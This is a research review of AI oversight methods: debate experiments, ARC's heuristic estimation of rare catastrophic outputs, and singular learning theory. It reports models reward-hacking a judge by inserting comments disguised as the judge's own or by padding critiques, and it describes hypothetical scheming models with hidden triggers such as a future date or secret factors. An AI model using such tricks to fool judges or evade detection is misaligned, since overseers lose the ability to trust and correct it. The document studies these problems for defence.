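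In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks. Debate's advantages over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-story experiments, and debate did not consistently beat the simplest baseline, in which the judge answers without help.

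Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions where debate does help such a judge. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

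Debate improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Where it helped, the critic distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

The two pairs without a gain met neither condition. Without a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, judging the larger gpt-oss-120B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this share fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions may just be signs of more capable models.

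Still, this experiment comes close to testing an assumption of the theory. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob names a step and the judge checks it. A judge who only reports that Alice and Bob disagree is not following that protocol, however good Bob's objection is. The researchers also found that the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain and that further exchanges added nothing measurable.

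These results do not show how well debate works as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and others, 2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, using chess-style ratings of the players' strength. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but success declined in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. Such measurements cannot show whether a theorem is true, but they indicate how soon a real judge might fail to meet its conditions.

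### People who begin with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) again used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiments recorded what a total of 507 participants believed before and after.

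Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges still chose the wrong claim more than four times in ten. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, although that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

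Weaker language models gave mixed results as judges. When no one had tried to give the models false beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were already accurate before debate, so these comparisons provide less evidence about judges who find the questions too hard.

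In theoretical work earlier in 2026, Voudouris and others showed that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this proposal in part of their study. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges brought a significant improvement. In discussions among similar judges, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than one who alone held the wrong answer. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse, which fits the argument for diverse juries.

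### Debate as a reward

All but one of these experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge reach a verdict. The 2018 proposal was to train AI on those verdicts, which may stop being useful once a model has spent thousands of training steps learning to influence them. Exploiting errors in the training signal in this way is called reward hacking.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls. They could then calculate what would happen if either side chose its most successful options. On coding problems, accuracy fell when they chose the solutions that a weak judge preferred. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further in coding and grid puzzles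 but reduced accuracy in formal mathematical proofs.

Making the critic choose its most effective objections had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the chosen solutions. This is weak evidence that debate can work in practice even if the opponent doesn't always give the best possible reply, which the theorems assume it does. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, which may have been too easy to need a strong critic, and the estimates became noisier as the critic got stronger. Because the experiment only chose among existing answers, it also could not reveal a trick that a model learns across many questions.

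Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the models themselves. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticises her solution.
3. A weaker judge, which never changes during training, gives eight separate verdicts.
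4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob receives the rest.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress and to set an approximate upper limit by training Alice directly on them. In the baseline, Alice faced the judge alone.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
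| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the results with the judge alone and those with the correct answers. This estimate comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the correct answers, and the authors acknowledge that their statistical method overstates its certainty.

The two-point gain matters less than the difference later in training. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments disguised as the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained them, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is useful for tasks without known answers, where developers cannot tell when to stop training.

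Bob also found ways to exploit the judge. In early runs his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Instructing him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since his reward came only from Alice's losses. Kenton and colleagues compare their training run with a similar one on easier problems, in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. They think debate training will probably lead to hacked judges unless developers restrict the debaters.

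In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debate with a critic that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than the judge alone. This result conflicts with Arcadia's, possibly because Arcadia's method could not have shown Alice gradually learning to defeat a fixed critic across thousands of problems.

### Did training reach the equilibrium?

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) divides a debate-based argument for safety between theory, which should show that debaters are honest at equilibrium, and experiments, which should provide evidence that training has reached that equilibrium.

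Kenton and colleagues made a modest start on the second by matching Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice appeared to stop improving after about 40% of the run and Bob after about 25%, and the researchers saw no clear cycle of strategies beating one another in turn.

This is consistent with an equilibrium but doesn't establish one, because the test compared only neighbouring versions from a single run. Another experiment suggests a different reason Bob might stop improving. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise errors and still fail to persuade a judge whose verdicts are erratic or hard to change.

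Reaching this game's equilibrium would not confirm the existing theorems either. Alice did not split her solution into subclaims, and Bob did not estimate probabilities as he does in prover-estimator debate. The judge ruled on the final answer rather than the disputed step. If Bob showed that a step was wrong, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer was right anyway. That would remove much of the reduction in the judge's work that debate promises in theory.

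The table below lists the experiments with the assumptions they test. The last column shows whether the debate papers in the previous section's timeline used each experiment. An experiment counts as used only if it led to a change in a definition, assumption or protocol.

| Experiment | Assumption tested | Result | Used by a later theory paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two studies, 2022 | Arguments help a judge tell truth from lies | No benefit from short arguments | No |
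| Michael and others, 2023 | An honest debater with evidence can convince a judge | Debate beat consultancy with human debaters | No |
| Khan and others, 2024 | Skill in debate favours the truth | Judges' accuracy rose with debaters' skill | No |
| Kenton and others, 2024 | Debate helps a judge who lacks skill | No consistent gain over answering alone | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Skill gained in training favours the truth | Judges' accuracy rose as debaters trained | No |
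| Engels and others, 2025 | Oversight survives a gap in ability | Success fell as the gap widened | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | The judge checks a disputed claim | Gains for three of five pairs | No |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | A strong opponent is necessary | No measurable gain from a stronger critic | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Training settles on good strategies | Less reward hacking, and partial signs of convergence | None published since |
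| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Judges can overcome their errors, especially in juries | Gains for people, mixed results for models | None published since |

None of these experiments ran prover-estimator debate, measured how stable real arguments are, or was designed to produce obfuscated arguments. Lack of contact with theorists doesn't explain this, since Brown-Cohen is also an author of both DeepMind studies.

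### What no theorem can show

The argument for these experiments is that they can answer questions that proofs can't. A proof that honesty wins under optimal play doesn't show whether current models play well enough for it to matter, or whether a judge will prefer a long critique to a correct one. Researchers had to do a training run to discover that Bob needed a word limit. Arcadia Alignment also argues for starting with code and mathematics because, if debate training fails where researchers can check the answers, it will almost certainly fail where they can't.

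Whether persuasion favours truth also depends on the debaters, judges and subjects. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed, and concluded that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is encouraging for honesty, but a model that believes something false would have the same advantage when arguing for it. The experiments by Khan and others are also evidence that persuasion favours truth, while Bob's success with long critiques is evidence against it. Together, these results suggest that persuasion favours truth only when the judge can check the debaters' claims.

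Theorists could still use the answers. They could include the share of disputes that a judge really checks, which Elasky and colleagues measured, as a probability in a theorem, much as doubly-efficient debate did with human disagreement. They could then calculate how much checking a protocol needs to make honesty the better strategy, and experimenters could find out which judges check that much.

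## Heuristic arguments: how the theory was narrowed until experiments could test it

People could play debate as soon as someone had written down the rules, but ARC's theorists took about three years to develop a standard that experimenters could apply. They began by asking how mathematicians make good estimates of things they cannot prove, and whether an algorithm could make such estimates about a neural network.

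### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general method for estimating quantities by deduction when a proof is out of reach. The title refers to a common shortcut in such estimates, treating two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a circuit has three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when the first two bits are both 1 and the last two are both 1. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so if they were unrelated, the circuit would output 1 in a sixteenth of cases. But both conditions include the middle bit. Pointing this out raises the estimate to an eighth, which is correct because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

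A heuristic argument is a chain of steps like these. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal description of a quantity and some heuristic arguments, and returns a number. A new argument can change the number, as the shared bit did.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer gives an example from number theory. The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, just over a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and their scores add up to −20. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, which gives an average of −0.02. A heuristic estimator can instead presume that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score has no bearing on another's. The unchecked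 numbers then contribute zero, and the estimate is −20 divided by 2^30, or about −0.00000002.

Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common. They have not proved that the scores are unrelated, although this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC claims that whenever such a presumption fails, there is a reason, and that an estimator given this reason would produce a better answer. Winer calls this the no-coincidence principle.

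### Why sampling misses rare catastrophes

Developers usually measure how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting. If a behaviour occurs on one input in ten billion, a billion runs have about a 90% chance of never producing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave two reasons to care about behaviours this rare. People may run a deployed model on far more inputs than its developers tested, and the inputs may change in ways that make the behaviour much more common, especially if someone chooses them to cause it.

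Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model would probably notice inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the resulting articles might convince the model. If the estimator identified three neurons that each check a different detail, and determined that the model misbehaves when all three are active, it could estimate the probability of misbehaviour without anyone finding an input that triggers it.

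In a similar example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10^-18, so sampling would need roughly 10^18 runs, which would take more than 30 years at a billion runs per second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

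This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If all three were the same test in different forms, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator for safety therefore needs reliable information about how a model's parts are related. In the plan Winer describes, researchers would monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into advice for the estimator. They would then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe.

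### The 2024 experiments

Wu and Hilton tried estimation on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from eight sources such as Python code and Spanish text. The "catastrophe" was a harmless event in which the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

For each model and source, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

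Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, an occurrence of the rare output on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One method adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

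Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to ARC's theory, recorded the network's activations just before the output and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, on the presumption that the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, which a sorting trick made quick to count. The method did not have to find any input that caused the event. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

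Both versions of importance sampling beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The version of importance sampling that adjusted tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the version that used a random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more there.

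So the method built on the presumption of independence did worse than methods that search for bad inputs. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue it, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. Such cases are easy to construct with cryptography. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a given output is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. A method that doesn't search might reduce risks that adversarial training misses.

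The experiment was a weak test of the theory. The decomposition used only the network's last layer, so it couldn't show how much using the rest of the network's structure would help. Hilton also acknowledged that the distinction between methods that use the model's internals and those that don't was somewhat arbitrary, since the importance-sampling methods used gradients.

In 2025 he explained that ARC had responded to the result by going "back to basics" with networks simpler than a one-layer language model, because it still had theoretical reasons to expect methods based on a model's internals to win eventually. Work on improving methods for language models has also continued. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of task and the same range of probabilities. It introduces a new way of scoring estimates and a method that breaks a rare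 event into a series of less rare steps, so that a probability of one in 100 million might become eight steps of one in ten. This could be useful to people who test models, but a method based on sampled runs can't show whether deduction can replace them, which is what ARC wants to know.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC had previously tried to judge explanations by how many bits of surprise they removed. According to Hilton, it was always confusing why an explanation had to meet those criteria. In 2025 the theorists adopted the easier-to-check goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

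Their conjecture, the matching sampling principle, covers every kind of network. For each kind there should be an estimator G, and for each setting θ of the weights there should be an explanation π no longer than the weights themselves, up to a constant factor. Given this explanation and any error tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
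- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, with both averaged over random questions.
- It is mechanistic.

Written out, the second condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here M_θ(c, x) is the network's output, x is a random input and c is a randomly chosen question about the network. For ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance of a single output. Averaging 10,000 random runs meets the same limit. ARC's first formulation required an estimate of only one number, so an explanation could have satisfied it by simply containing the answer. The random question c was added to prevent this.

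The word "mechanistic" is still informal. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in a whole network or in its parts. A mechanistic estimator can run the network on some inputs, even random ones, as in the example with prime factors, but it can't generalise from them without a reason. Hilton said that people at ARC can confidently classify most cases, although they don't have a definition that outsiders could apply.

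To see why the principle might be true, suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but its output depends only on the first ten. These ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the outputs for them look like coin flips. With 512 random runs, sampling typically misses the true average by about 2.2 percentage points. An estimator that uses only the ten relevant bits can check 512 different settings and assume that half the remaining outputs are ones, which cuts the typical error to about 1.1 points. After 1,024 checks it has the exact answer, while sampling is still off by about 1.6 points. Knowing the structure never hurts, but in a case like this it doesn't help much until the checks are nearly complete. ARC therefore asks for an estimator that matches sampling in general, and hopes that such an estimator will do far better on trained networks, because they contain much more structure.

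An explanation is useless in practice if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, building the explanation would double the total computing time.

Oliver Daniels had called in 2024 for concrete methods of heuristic estimation. The principle gave ARC a concrete standard for judging such methods, and the theorists could now check whether a method met it for a chosen kind of network.

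### Problems without learned structure

They began with problems where all the numbers are random, so there is no learned structure to explain. In one, several random planes pass through the centre of a ball, each with one side marked. The task is to estimate what share of the ball lies on the marked side of every plane. For two planes, the presumption of independence gives a quarter. If the directions of the marked sides are 60 degrees apart, the correct answer is a third, so a good estimate has to account for the angles.

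ARC's method adds one plane at a time. After each step it replaces the growing formula with a simpler polynomial that keeps the most useful information, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially. The same approach estimates how many ways there are to satisfy a random logical formula. In both cases it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC's method for estimating the permanent of one kind of random matrix is still further behind. The permanent is a sum of products of a matrix's entries. The method relies on diagonalising the problem, which has generally worked only when the functions involved have a lot of symmetry.

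The next step was to study random neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiments), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training starts. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), without running the network.

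### Passing distributions through a network

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function. The experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's weighted sum follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.

Now suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the output of one such neuron to −0.5 times the output of another, and the two are independent. Its weighted sum has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43, both exact apart from rounding. The simplest method then treats this sum as Gaussian too, which gives an average output of about 0.37 after the next ReLU. The true average is about 0.32, so the estimate is 15% too high, because a sum of only two such terms is far from Gaussian.

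In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so the Gaussian approximation is much better. What remains of the error can be reduced with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks them up to some order K:

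1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. Use the layer's weights to compute the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. Approximate the cumulants after the activation function, dropping terms that matter little in a wide network.
4. Repeat for every layer, and return the estimated mean of the output.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced the general method in 2022. For wide random networks, its accuracy depends on two additional details, which came from a mathematical analysis of the errors. First, the algorithm has to calculate the variance of each neuron's activity more carefully than the covariances between different neurons. The covariances shrink as the network gets wider, so crude approximations of them do little harm, but the variances don't shrink. Second, the algorithm tracks an extra summary number when K is odd.

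With these details, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. When Wu and colleagues removed both details in an experiment, the error stopped shrinking as n grew, as their analysis had predicted.

### Where the method beats sampling and where depth breaks it

The main theorem states that, for networks of fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows with the network's width. The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

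A theorem about very wide networks doesn't guarantee anything at a particular width, so Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They used about 17 billion sampled runs to establish the correct answers. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm fell behind sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

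Each layer adds to the approximation error. The paper conjectures that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when K is 4. The paper's measurements roughly fit the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. An average of sampled runs, by contrast, is equally accurate at any depth. A wider network would restore the algorithm's advantage over sampling at eight layers. Nobody yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth keeps growing. ARC has since made a random eight-layer network the subject of a public contest.

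The result on rare events is more relevant to safety. The researchers estimated how often an output in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, and compared their algorithm with 5,695 sampled runs, which used about the same computing power. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, the algorithm's relative error stayed below 30%, while sampling did worse in this range than guessing zero. The 2024 decomposition had also beaten direct sampling, but it needed thousands of sampled runs of the model. The 2026 algorithm needs none, although the researchers tested it on a much simpler kind of network.

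These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because the code described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has not been seriously optimised for hardware. The researchers also used the estimates in place of sampled runs to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because a network stops being random as soon as it begins to learn.

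### Trained networks

ARC compares its project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is to update an explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may become important, and an algorithm that drops everything above a fixed order will miss them. ARC suspects that advice about which ones to track would solve this, but it doesn't yet have a way to produce that advice.

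The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how much work remains. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks. The researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and tried to explain three of them well enough to estimate their accuracy.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
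|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that can compete |

The smallest network divides its inputs into six regions and applies a linear rule in each. In four regions the rule is always right. In the other two, a pair of coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, and the mismatch leads to an error rate of about one in 13,000. A few calculations give this figure, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

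The researchers also applied their older standard, the count of surprising facts. They had to check 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the parameters and four comparisons between coefficients, at one bit each. The two close matches added about 22 bits, for a total of about 40. An explanation counts as complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network, and this condition is plausibly met here.

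Checking every region becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers instead looked for neurons that compute recognisable functions. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen so far except the latest, and others track the largest number with a different entry left out. They accounted for five of the 16 neurons this way, and understood the idea well enough to build a network by hand that scored 99%, better than the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons had denser connections, and small approximation errors added up, so the researchers could describe much of what the trained network does but couldn't calculate how often it succeeds.

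A random network with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the 432-parameter network. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods are therefore limited by the lack of a way to describe what training has put into the weights, not by size alone. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough, and has posed the 432-parameter network as an open challenge.

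### Did the experiments test the conjecture?

For random networks, the experiments mostly checked the theory's predictions at realistic sizes. The theorem already guaranteed that the algorithm would win at sufficient width, and the measurements showed that a width of 256 neurons was enough at moderate depth. They also supported the conjecture about depth. If the error had grown differently, the theorists would have had to revise their analysis. But the experiments could not have refuted the matching sampling principle, because a bad estimate might only show that this particular algorithm is bad.

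The principle is hard to refute by experiment because it is a claim that a good estimator and a good explanation exist. Researchers can confirm this for one kind of network by producing them, but years of failure on the 432-parameter network would not prove that they don't exist. The word "mechanistic" is also undefined, so someone has to judge whether a successful method counts as mechanistic.

Experiments helped by giving the theorists a target. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it found the details that made cumulant propagation accurate only because it had reoriented its research around outperforming sampling. Sampling is a demanding baseline, and comparing a method against it gives a clear result. ARC's experiments have so far played a more modest role than those in debate, where a person exposed a false assumption by exploiting it. They have shown the theorists which estimates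 are not yet good enough.

The two halves of the problem also differ in how easily many researchers can share the work. Winer considers the search for estimators for new kinds of computation "extremely parallelizable", because academics can each take a class of functions they know well. The other half is turning learned structure into advice, where he says ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial problem that it fully understands. This half is hard to share among many people until someone can state the problem.

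### Objections from a former insider

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from late 2023 to early 2025. In a series of posts written after he left, he described three obstacles and gave the full plan close to zero chance of success. By his account, ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious version a 10% to 20% chance.

The first concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and no analysis of the network will derive this from first principles. An algorithm that searches for explanations could waste compute on such facts, or it could treat too much as brute fact and miss the deception it was meant to detect. ARC has avoided the problem so far by studying small networks that solve formal tasks.

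Winer's answer is to sample the world but analyse the model's internals mechanistically. Sampling is the only way to learn how often people ask for help with homework, for example, and he considers it acceptable because natural data has not been optimised to fool anyone. The model needs mechanistic analysis because training may have optimised it to do so. This division is reasonable, but it becomes less secure as models write more of the text that other models read. Agents now receive outputs from other systems, which training may also have optimised to mislead. Filtering out model-written text might help if the filters can keep up.

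Matolcsi's second obstacle is mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan meant to identify when a model produces a good-looking result for an unusual reason. A model might, for example, tamper with a camera to hide a theft. The detector would need to distinguish this from an honest response to a new situation, which is also unusual. Matolcsi argued that nobody has a concrete algorithm for this, and that a model that had been scheming throughout training would have the same "usual" reason for everything it did. ARC largely agrees with him about the current state of the work. Winer wrote that he couldn't even begin to explain how such detection would work, and that it was mostly set aside for now. He lists it as an optional part of the plan.

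The last obstacle is that a scheming model could wait for an extremely rare signal. For example, it might misbehave only after seeing the factors of a particular huge number that nobody knows how to factorise. Random inputs would contain those factors so rarely that even an excellent estimator might reasonably give a negligible risk. Hilton's talk suggests that researchers could define the input distribution indirectly, for example as "inputs that contain the correct factors", and have the estimator work from that description, even if they couldn't produce such an input themselves. ARC has not shown that an estimator can do this for a trained network.

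Hilton and Mark Xu, another ARC researcher, replied to Matolcsi's posts. They didn't dispute that the obstacles were real, but they disagreed with him about whether ARC could overcome them. Hilton granted that the programme was daunting, and Christiano expected solutions to all three obstacles. The later results about random networks don't count against Matolcsi's case, because his obstacles arise only in networks that have learned something.

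### Ten per cent, and a deadline

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano, who had returned to ARC as its executive director, estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He described ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan.

He divided it into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so if training can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. Mathematicians have found such explanations by hand for thousands of phenomena, but he thinks the second bet is less likely than not to hold for neural networks.

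Christiano estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expected its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The 10% estimate is close to the low end of the range Matolcsi attributed to ARC's researchers, so the two men mostly agree that the plan will probably fail, and disagree more about whether a 10% chance is realistic and worth the effort.

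Christiano also called the project a specific and falsifiable bet, and wrote that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That would be between February and August 2027. The verdict would have to rest on judgement, since no experiment can show that explanations don't exist. Two signs to look for are whether anyone finds a competitive estimate for the 432-parameter network, and whether ARC can solve even a toy problem in which an estimator uses advice about learned structure. Winer wrote that continued failure to find good examples of this kind "will be a huge red flag".

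## Developmental interpretability: a theory of learning and the quantity experimenters measure

ARC's theorists lack a way to describe what training puts into a network's weights. Developmental interpretability researchers start with the training run. They look for periods when the network's structure changes, then try to work out what formed during them.

Developmental interpretability draws on singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed before the agenda existed and set out in his main book on the subject in 2009. He developed it for Bayesian statistics, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of a model's parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. When Timaeus launched, it and Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne therefore already had theorems, but they needed to find out whether the theorems were useful for networks trained in the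 ordinary way.

### Why neural networks are singular

In the models of classical statistics, any change to the parameters changes the predictions, but many changes to a neural network's parameters have no effect. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Statisticians call a model regular if every parameter setting gives different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions, and singular otherwise.

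Two models with two weights each show why this matters. The first has two independent inputs and predicts w1x1 + w2x2. The second multiplies one input by both weights in turn and predicts w1w2x. If the right answer is always zero and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error, or loss, is w1² + w2² for the first model and w1²w2² for the second. The first model has zero loss only if both weights are zero, while the second has zero loss if either weight is zero, so its zero-loss settings form a cross.

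The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the set of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the permitted loss ε gets smaller. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the volume of this set is proportional to ε^λ. For the first model, the set is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. For the second, it is a band around the cross, and the band's area shrinks roughly like √ε, so λ is 1/2. The table gives the share of settings that are nearly perfect when both weights lie between −1 and 1.

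| Permitted loss | Loss w1² + w2² | Loss w1²w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) informally interprets λ as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an already small error. The first model needs one bit and the second needs half a bit, so the second is simpler in this sense, although both have two parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower and depends on the data as well as the model.

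### Why learning should come in stages

After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives most of its probability to the region of parameter space with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved that, for large n, a region's free energy is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the lowest loss in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

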